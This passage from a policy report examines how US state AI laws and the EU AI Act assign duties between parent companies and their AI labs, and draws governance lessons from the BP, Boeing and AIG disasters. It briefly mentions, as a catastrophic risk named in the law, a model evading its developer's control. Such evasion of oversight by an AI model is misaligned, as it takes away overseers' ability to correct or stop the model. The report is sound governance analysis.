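The new AI laws are separate from these rules about lawsuits, and each defines the responsible company in its own way. California's applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, according to the text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. A developer is large if it and its affiliates (parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies) together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

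A lab with no sales of its own therefore counts as large if it belongs to Alphabet. But the parent's revenue is used only to classify the lab's size, and the law does not make the parent responsible for the lab's duties. The distinction between parent and lab makes no difference at Meta, because the parent itself trains the models. At SpaceX, the developer would normally be xAI rather than the parent.

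A large developer must cover internal use in its framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

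Large developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with the developer's officers and directors every quarter. If the lab is a division, those directors are the parent's. If it is a subsidiary, they are the subsidiary's directors, whom the parent appoints, and the law does not require anyone to tell the parent's board. A company need not share a report with an officer accused in it, but the law doesn't expressly forbid doing so. Meta's policy of sending every complaint to the two officers who approve launches may therefore be legal, but it is unwise.

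The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. This exception could cover Google's agreement with the Pentagon. However, Google sells to the American government through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector. If that subsidiary signed a contract and a different company trained Gemini, a court would have to decide whether the exception applies.

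California still has time to clarify some of these points. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists which companies it should cover among the choices the state has yet to make.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in March 2026, it defines a developer and its affiliates the same way California's law does. It also requires summaries of risks from internal use. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

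New York also requires each large developer to disclose its owners in a statement filed with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The developer must renew the statement every two years or when ownership of the model changes. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 50% of the developer. That would reveal SpaceX's ownership of xAI, but it might not reveal the founders' control of Alphabet, because they have most of the votes with much less than half of the shares.

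New York's law defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If two companies in a group trained a model together, the state could plausibly treat them as one developer, so neither could say that the other had done the essential part. But another clause lets a developer argue that someone else, possibly a sister company, was responsible for a harm.

Illinois has passed a similar law with the same revenue test, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. The law's most important addition is a yearly audit by an outside firm, starting in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor who checks only the lab could miss a decision the parent made.

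### The EU AI Act

European Union law applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. This is the company that develops the model, or has another company develop it, and places it on the European market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission published guidelines on the definition in July 2025, reproduced by PPC Land (2025). If one company trains a model for another that sells it, the seller is the provider. A group therefore can't avoid responsibility simply by moving its researchers into a separate company. But it has some choice about which company becomes the provider, since it decides whose name goes on the model.

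Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious effects on public health and safety. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must base decisions to develop, release and use a model on whether its risks are acceptable, and must assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. Those levels ought to include a head office that sets the lab's deadlines.

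The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but does not separately list Alphabet, Google's parent. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers severe risks. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code restricted innovation, according to Kroet (2025). It must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

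### Duties that could fall between two companies

These definitions work best when one company trains, tests and sells a model. The table shows what might happen when several companies in a group share the work. The European entries follow the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts.

| Situation | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| One company trains a model and another sells it | The company that trained it has the duties | The seller has them if the other company trained the model on its behalf |
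| The lab gives an unreleased model to a sister company | A public report is due only if the sister company is a "third party", which the law does not define | The model is on the market if the lab supplies it commercially in the EU |
| A sister company retrains the model | Unclear whether it becomes a developer too | It becomes a provider if it acts for itself and uses over a third of the original computing power |
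| The developer's own staff use an unreleased model | The framework must cover this use, with regular summaries to the state | The model is on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU |

The second row matters for a company like Waymo. Suppose Google gave Waymo a new frontier model. If Waymo counted as a third party, Google would have to publish a report on the model's risks by the time it handed the model over. If not, Google might say that the law treated this as internal use, and send the state a confidential summary instead. But Google could also argue that Waymo's use was not Google's internal use, in which case neither duty would clearly apply. California could close the gap by defining every use within a corporate group as either deployment or internal use.

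EU rules have a different gap. If a lab clearly prohibits use of its model in the EU, and a company that received the model elsewhere builds it into a European product anyway, that company becomes the provider. Within a corporate group, this could shift the provider's duties to a product subsidiary that never tested the model and has no authority over the people who did. A regulator would probably examine such an arrangement closely, because the parent controls both companies and could have told the subsidiary to obey the lab's restriction.

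### The largest possible penalties

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states' penalties apply only to large developers. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

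The table applies these limits to Alphabet, which reported revenue of $402.8 billion for 2025. It also shows how they would apply if the law counted a lab by itself. Google DeepMind does not publish its own revenue, so one column assumes a lab that sells nothing. Another uses the 2025 revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X as well as xAI.

| Law | Group with Alphabet's revenue | Lab alone, with $3.2 billion in revenue | Lab alone, with no revenue |
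|---|---|---|---|
| California, ten violations | $10 million | $10 million | None, because the lab is not "large" |
| New York, ten violations | $28 million | $28 million | None, because the lab is not "large" |
| EU, one fine | $12.1 billion | $96 million | €15 million |

Alphabet takes in $10 million in revenue in about 13 minutes. The affiliate rule still matters because it stops a rich group from escaping the state penalties altogether by developing its AI in a lab with no sales. The maximum European fine equals 11 days of Alphabet's revenue, enough to influence parent-company executives who care only about money.

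It is uncertain whether the EU can count the whole group's revenue when it fines the provider of a general-purpose AI model. For most other violations of the AI Act, the fine depends on the revenue of an "undertaking" (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER XII*), a word that in EU competition law can cover a parent and its subsidiaries together. The article on general-purpose models instead refers to the revenue of the "provider". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out the procedure for these fines but does not mention parents or group revenue.

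This hardly matters for Google, because it is probably the provider and has nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. It could matter a lot for SpaceX, because Starlink's sales would be excluded from the calculation if xAI is the provider and only its own revenue counts. The Commission could answer that fines must be "dissuasive", and that a fine based on a small subsidiary's revenue would not deter the parent. The EU's courts would have to settle the question.

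In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings, which may worry a parent company more than a fine. If Google had built that model into Search and its office software, the order could disrupt those products too. SpaceX has told investors that xAI faces regulatory risk under the European, Californian and New York laws, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

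### Who would compensate the victims?

None of these penalties goes to people injured by a model. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that California's law does not make developers liable for downstream harm. The state does let safety staff sue if their employer retaliates against them. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on violations of their laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Injured people must rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, and if the lab is a subsidiary, limited liability may again be an obstacle.

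The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make it easier for victims to win. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Even if Congress passed the bill, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Its effect on corporate groups would depend on who counts as a developer. If only the company that trained the model counts, a parent could put its lab in a subsidiary with few assets, and victims might win their case but be unable to collect. Congress could prevent this by making the parent liable too, or by requiring enough insurance to cover a severe accident.

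## What do accidents in other large companies show?

An official inquiry into an accident can establish who cut a budget, who saw the danger coming and why nobody acted in time. Investigators have read the internal emails and reports of BP, Boeing and the insurer AIG after one part of each company caused a disaster. No inquiry on this scale has yet examined an AI lab.

### BP's Texas City refinery

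On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. In *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, traces the causes from the control room to BP's head office in London.

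BP acquired the refinery in its merger with the American oil company Amoco. In 1999 BP's chief executive told the merged company's business units to cut their cash costs to at least 25% below the 1998 level by 2001. The head of refining called the target a directive. Texas City came close to meeting it by cutting inspection, maintenance staff, training courses and fire drills. One refinery manager refused to make the full cut because he or she thought it would be unsafe after years of savings.

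Capital spending at Texas City fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, mostly under Amoco, the refinery's owner before BP. But BP's London headquarters had good information about the effects. In 2002 an internal study warned of a possible "major site incident" and recommended $235 million of extra maintenance spending. Two months later, the executive in charge of refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode".

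In late 2004, after three major accidents had killed three workers at BP's Texas City refinery that year, head office asked for another 25% budget cut. The refinery's manager got less than half of it restored. Texas City had just earned more than $1 billion, the most of any BP refinery, but BP limited the capital it gave to refining because the business was volatile. A head office that compares units by their financial returns, as in Stein's model of winner-picking, can easily underfund repairs whose main benefit is preventing accidents.

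BP disputed the link between money and the explosion. Its own investigation did not find that budget decisions were a critical factor or an immediate cause, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal Probe Cites Budget Cuts for BP Plant Blast*. BP also set up an independent 11-member panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker. The panel could not determine whether BP had ever intentionally withheld safety funding to cut costs, though it believed the company had not always provided enough (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The evidence that cuts weakened the refinery is therefore much stronger than the evidence that an executive knowingly accepted a higher risk of an explosion.

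### Counting the wrong accidents

BP's executives thought Texas City was becoming safer because fewer workers were getting hurt. Most injuries at a refinery come from slips, falls and vehicles. The industry calls preventing these personal safety, and calls preventing leaks, fires and explosions process safety. The two need different precautions, and at Texas City measures of personal safety improved while measures of process safety got worse.

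| Measure at Texas City | What happened | Effect on bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to individual workers | "Best ever" rate by July 2004 | The only safety measure in the 2003–2004 bonus plan |
| Leaks and other losses of containment | Up from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 | None |
| Process-safety tasks completed | Down from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 | None after 2003 |

Cost measures determined half of the bonus and safety a tenth. The injury rate also left out deaths, so the deaths of three workers in 2004 did not raise it. BP's executives considered stepping in at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

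A hypothetical example shows how misleading such a rate can be. Suppose a refinery has 20 minor injuries a year and a 5% yearly chance of an explosion that would injure 200 people, which makes an average of 30 injuries a year. Managers then halve the minor injuries to ten, while neglected maintenance doubles the chance of an explosion to 10%. The average is still 30, but in the nine years out of ten without an explosion, the managers will report that injuries have halved.

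An AI company could make the same mistake. Its staff can count a chatbot's offensive answers every day, and directors might take a falling count as evidence that the company's models are safe in general. But they would learn almost nothing from the count about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

### What BP's safety staff knew

Amoco had a central process-safety group that reported to a senior vice president. After merging with Amoco, BP dismantled the group and left most of its work to the business units. At the Texas City refinery, a manager and four coordinators oversaw the safety reviews for 1,500 to 2,000 plant changes a year. From 2001 to 2004, they belonged to a department that served several sites, and did not report directly to the head of the refinery. The Baker panel described the result across BP's American refineries as "a number of weak process safety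 voices".

People at BP's Texas City refinery understood the danger before the explosion. In August 2004, the process-safety manager showed that the refinery accounted for more than 90% of the year's losses from process-safety accidents in BP's refining business. The site's 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

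But they did not control the budget, and the managers they had to persuade kept changing. Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the panel's inquiry. Consultants who surveyed the workforce in late 2004 said they had never seen so many changes of leadership in so short a time. Workers told the consultants that managers could put off repairs because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch". AI labs change managers often too, and the head of a lab who postpones a difficult safety project may have moved on before anyone needs it.

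Safety reports also lost warnings as they moved up the company. Staff in the refining business combined Texas City's yearly safety report with those of other refineries, and managers above them condensed the result again for the chief executive. The 2004 version praised "real advancements" in safety and mentioned neither the three accidents nor the deaths. A committee of BP's board received yearly reports that covered process safety, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel. But the figures that formally reached the level of the refining business no longer showed how individual refineries were doing.

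The panel also found large differences between refineries owned by the same company. It described Cherry Point, in Washington State, as very open and trusting, but found no such environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. All five American refineries had serious weaknesses in process safety, but local managers evidently had considerable influence over whether workers dared to report them.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

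Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

Boeing's leaders wanted to match a new Airbus model quickly and to promise airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need expensive simulator training. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. This gave managers a reason to treat MCAS as a minor addition to a familiar aircraft, since a major new system might have meant more training.

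The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several warnings from inside the company. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. A Boeing test pilot had earlier taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not report that result to the FAA, which had to approve the aircraft.

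Some of the people who should have caught the problem worked for Boeing, because the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve parts of a design on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's engineers also answered mainly to the business leaders of each aircraft programme, so an engineer who wanted to delay the MAX had to convince someone whose job was to deliver it.

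The committee's investigators, relying on whistleblowers, said "schedule pressure was visible to all Boeing employees" on the programme, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan. That is a reason for care with its judgements of motive, but much of its evidence is Boeing's own emails and test results. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) shows that the committee also blamed the engineers' faulty technical assumptions and the FAA's weak oversight, so pressure from managers was only part of the explanation.

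Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing in their duty of oversight. In September 2021, the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn let most of the case against the directors proceed. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), she found that the shareholders had made a good enough case that the board had no system for hearing about aircraft safety and had not responded properly to warnings, including press reports about the crashes. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mostly financial risk.

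In *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, Boeing's directors stressed that the judge had ruled early in the case and on a partial record. They settled two months later, so no court heard the full evidence. Their insurers paid the company $237.5 million.

BP's board had a committee that received diluted safety reports, and Boeing's board had no safety committee. Both boards could truthfully have said that nobody had told them how serious the problems were. A parent company's board that wants to avoid this with an AI lab would have to ask for specific results, such as the worst finding from each model's tests.

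### AIG Financial Products

AIG Financial Products, a small subsidiary, helped bring down AIG, one of the world's largest insurers. In 2007 AIG had about 116,000 employees, and the subsidiary had about 400. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, examined the subsidiary's role in AIG's downfall.

The unit sold credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance on bonds. A bank paid a small yearly fee, and AIG promised to cover the loss if the bonds failed. Banks trusted the promise because the parent guaranteed the unit's debts and had the highest credit rating until 2005. The value of the bonds covered rose from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007. Nearly $80 billion of that covered bundles of debt that included many risky mortgages.

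Head office liked the fees, which seemed to carry almost no risk. The unit used a model that estimated, with 99.85% confidence, that owners of the safest slices of these bundles would never suffer a real loss. But many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash as security if the bonds' market price fell or AIG lost its credit rating. AIG could therefore run out of cash even if every bond eventually paid in full, and the model did not cover that risk.

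In July 2007, the investment bank Goldman Sachs demanded $1.8 billion under these terms. AIG's chief executive, finance chief and chief risk officer told the commission they had not known about the terms until such demands began. The group's risk staff had studied the chance of default but had not examined the contracts closely enough to see what a fall in prices would do.

Joseph St. Denis, whom the unit had hired to strengthen its accounting, resigned in October 2007. He later told Congress that the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, had excluded him from discussions about the swaps' value because he might "pollute the process". In March 2008, AIG's federal supervisor criticised the company for letting the unit limit the access of the group's risk staff as questions about the swaps mounted.

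By September 2008 AIG could not meet demands for cash. The government lent it $85 billion and eventually committed about $182 billion in total. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed "a profound failure in corporate governance", especially in risk management.

Cassano maintained that the bonds were sound. The Federal Reserve later bought many of them and eventually made a profit, which partly supports his view. But AIG needed cash immediately and couldn't wait years for prices to recover. AIG also had problems outside the unit. Its life insurers had lent out securities and put much of the cash they received into mortgage bonds, on which they lost more than $20 billion.

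BP's head office put the Texas City refinery at risk by cutting its budget, and more independence might have helped the refinery resist the cuts. At AIG, a unit put the parent company at risk. Cassano, who ran the unit, had a great deal of independence and used it to keep risk staff out. An AI lab could be in either position. Its parent might hurry a launch, or the lab might sign a contract or give a model access to something important without anyone at head office understanding the terms.

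### Did safety committees work?

BP already had a board committee that monitored safety when its Texas City refinery exploded. Afterwards the company gave the committee better measures of process safety, added directors with relevant experience and hired an outside refinery expert to advise it. In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board accepted these steps in place of its own recommendation that BP appoint a director who specialised in refinery safety (U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*).

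In April 2010, between those changes and the agency's decision, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were on board that day, partly to praise the crew for seven years without a serious personal injury, a measure the Baker panel had warned BP about three years earlier.

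The panel had also recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years. But the monitor's job was to follow progress at the American refineries, and Deepwater Horizon was in a different business. A group can improve the unit that had the last accident while the next accident develops in another unit. Similarly, an AI company's committee that looks only at public chatbots might miss a model that the group's own engineers use.

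The changes did not prevent every disaster, even at the refineries. In 2022 a fire killed two workers at Toledo, one of the five refineries that the panel had examined. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board said in its report on the fire that everyone in the chemical industry should know about Texas City, according to its *Investigation Digest* (2025). The fire came seventeen years after the Texas City accident, and many of the people who had learned from that accident had presumably left.

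Boeing's safety committee can be examined in more detail because its papers became evidence in a second lawsuit. After the crashes, Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors and committed to having at least three directors with relevant expertise. It also separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Managers aimed to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours when practical.

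In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Nobody died. Investigators found that factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without four bolts, and that Boeing had no record of the work.

Shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed the case in August 2026. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, described a board that was attentive to safety and received "copious reporting" on manufacturing risks. Directors had heard about repairs, missing or unsuitable parts, poor record-keeping and defects from the supplier that built about 70% of each 737 MAX. In October 2023, they approved a $100 million investment in that supplier. But much of what they read was unrelated to the causes of the accident, and nothing alerted them that the company was breaking the law or faced a serious disaster.

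The committee clearly gave Boeing's directors better information and protected them in court. It is much harder to judge whether it made aircraft safer. The directors could see that repairs were a general problem, but a board committee could not check the four bolts itself. The committee may have prevented other accidents, but accidents that never happened would not appear in a lawsuit.

Such information can be difficult to interpret. In December 2023 managers told the committee that employees had used Speak Up, the company's channel for safety concerns, less than in the year before. That could have meant fewer problems on the factory floor, or more employees who thought reporting them was pointless or dangerous. Directors would have had to talk to employees to find out which. An AI lab's board would face the same uncertainty if complaints about its models fell.

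### Did separate reporting lines work?

Boeing also made its engineers report to the company's chief engineer instead of to the heads of aircraft programmes, and it created a safety organisation that reported to both the chief engineer and the board committee. This is similar to having AI testers work inside the lab but report to a manager outside it.

An expert panel that Congress had required the FAA to convene reviewed the results in February 2024. It found that Boeing's new structure made it harder for managers to interfere with the employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, but that managers could still retaliate against them through salaries and layoffs. The panel also found a disconnect between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

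BP tried something similar after Deepwater Horizon. It created a central safety division, placed some of that division's staff inside the businesses and gave them power to intervene in technical work. The company's most serious process-safety incidents fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2013. The drop is encouraging, but BP also sold Texas City and another large refinery in 2013, and a smaller company should have fewer accidents. BP also had another reason to be careful, since it was paying tens of billions of dollars for the spill.

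A less familiar remedy is to treat a reorganisation itself as a possible hazard. Chemical companies use a procedure called management of change, which requires staff to assess the risks of a change, such as a new pump or a different operating temperature, before making it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) asked for a federal requirement to assess mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts as well. BP's policy already required this for organisational changes, but staff at its Texas City refinery generally assessed them only through informal discussion. In a 2002 survey that the Board cites, only 44% of American chemical processing companies included organisational change in the procedure.

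AI developers could easily copy the practice of assessing a reorganization in writing before it happens. For example, before Google moved about 90 responsibility staff from its lab to its global affairs division, it could have written down which models the staff would still be able to examine, and how early. Someone could then have checked the answers six months later. What happened at Texas City suggests that the assessment would be useful only if someone had the power to delay the move.

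### Did chief risk officers work?

A chief risk officer is a senior executive who oversees a company's risks but does not run a business that takes them. AIG had one, but he did not know the terms of its most dangerous contracts, so appointing a chief risk officer does little by itself to control risk.

Research on banks suggests that the officer's standing matters. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American banks on the strength of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives and how that pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had less exposure to extreme losses during it. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks performed better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive.

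These studies compare many banks, including ones that survived, so they are better evidence than any single disaster. But a bank with cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans, so the officer may deserve only part of the credit. The researchers also measured losses to the banks themselves, while an AI lab's risk officer would have to protect outsiders whose losses might never appear in the company's accounts.

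JPMorgan Chase had a strong reputation for managing risk after the 2008 financial crisis, but in 2012 one of its units lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, in an episode known as the London Whale. A Senate inquiry found that the unit had exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. In January the bank had also adopted a new model that roughly halved the measured risk. The staff had limits and alarms, but managers treated the alarms as measurement errors. An AI developer that changes a dangerous-capability test just after a model does badly on it deserves suspicion too, even if the new test has real advantages.

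### Did ring-fencing work?

Ring-fencing separates one unit of a group legally and financially, so that losses can't spread freely between it and the rest. The United Kingdom has required its largest banks to do this since January 2019. Each banking group must keep most household deposits in a bank that is a separate company from its investment bank. That bank must deal with the rest of the group much as it would with outsiders, and at least half of its board, not counting the chair, must be independent directors.

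No large ring-fenced bank has failed since then, so nobody knows whether the separation would hold in a crisis. British banks survived the pandemic, but they had more capital than in 2008 and received heavy government support. An official review in 2022 concluded that the benefits of ring-fencing would probably shrink as other rules for handling failing banks took effect.

In a Bank of England working paper, Matthieu Chavaz and David Elliott found that ring-fencing led large banking groups to put more money into mortgages, because they could no longer use retail deposits to fund investment banking. Households could borrow more cheaply. But the large banks' share of the mortgage market grew, and smaller lenders, which the rule did not cover, responded by taking more risk.

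The government has also been willing to make exceptions. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the British subsidiary for £1, and the government changed the rules so that HSBC could support it. This was probably sensible, because the purchase protected many technology companies' deposits overnight. But it also shows that a government may relax ring-fencing rules in an emergency, when they are supposed to matter.

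The comparison with AI is loose because British law puts the fence around the depositors it wants to protect and keeps risky trading outside. A fence around an AI lab would enclose the source of the danger, so it would mainly protect the parent's other businesses. It could harm the public if it cut the lab off from profits that let it delay a launch, or stopped victims from collecting compensation from the parent. A better equivalent might be a fence around systems that the lab's models could damage, such as SpaceX's satellites or Google's security systems, with separate managers who can refuse a model access.

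### How far do these cases apply to AI?

Inquiries start with a disaster and look for its causes, which can make ordinary weaknesses seem more dangerous than they are. In 2004, BP's internal auditors reviewed safety audits from 35 business units and found problems with leadership and accountability in 28 of them. Texas City was one of the 28, but most of the other 27 had no disaster comparable to its explosion, so weak leadership alone was a poor predictor of where one would happen. Investigators who studied only Texas City would naturally see those problems as causes of the explosion.

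Investigators also know which warning turned out to be right. The engineer's question about a single sensor stands out now, but Boeing's managers received it along with many others. Someone who reviewed every email from worried staff at a successful company would probably find some that looked just as alarming. To learn how often such warnings signal real danger, researchers would also need records from companies where staff raised similar concerns and nothing happened.

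These inquiries also cannot establish that large groups are less safe than independent companies. Amoco's managers had cut spending at Texas City for years before BP took over the refinery, and contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell, which sold almost nothing else, killed three people. The cases help explain how a head office can miss a danger, but they are less useful for estimating how often that happens.

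The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, following the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, argued that the technical causes of accidents differ greatly but the organisational failures can be very similar. BP, Boeing and AIG fit that description fairly well. In each, someone close to the work knew something important that the directors did not. This problem is not specific to oil, aircraft or finance, and an AI lab with thousands of employees could easily have it.

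But the engineers at Texas City knew what made a refinery safe. Overfilled towers had caused trouble before, and BP's own policy called for replacing the type of vent stack that released the liquid. After earlier accidents at a BP refinery in Scotland, Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote that the underlying causes were "well established" from hundreds of major accidents worldwide. Companies could act on such knowledge. By 2025, chemical plants had improved where they put temporary buildings and how they dealt with tired workers, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion*.

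AI developers have no comparable history of severe accidents to learn from. A refinery inspector can measure the thickness of a pipe and estimate when it will burst, but when a tester finds no dangerous ability in a model, the model may be safe or the tester may have asked the wrong questions. If BP's executives had listened to their process-safety staff, they would have received mostly correct advice. An AI company's board could listen carefully to its best experts and still approve a dangerous model, because those experts had not recognised the danger.
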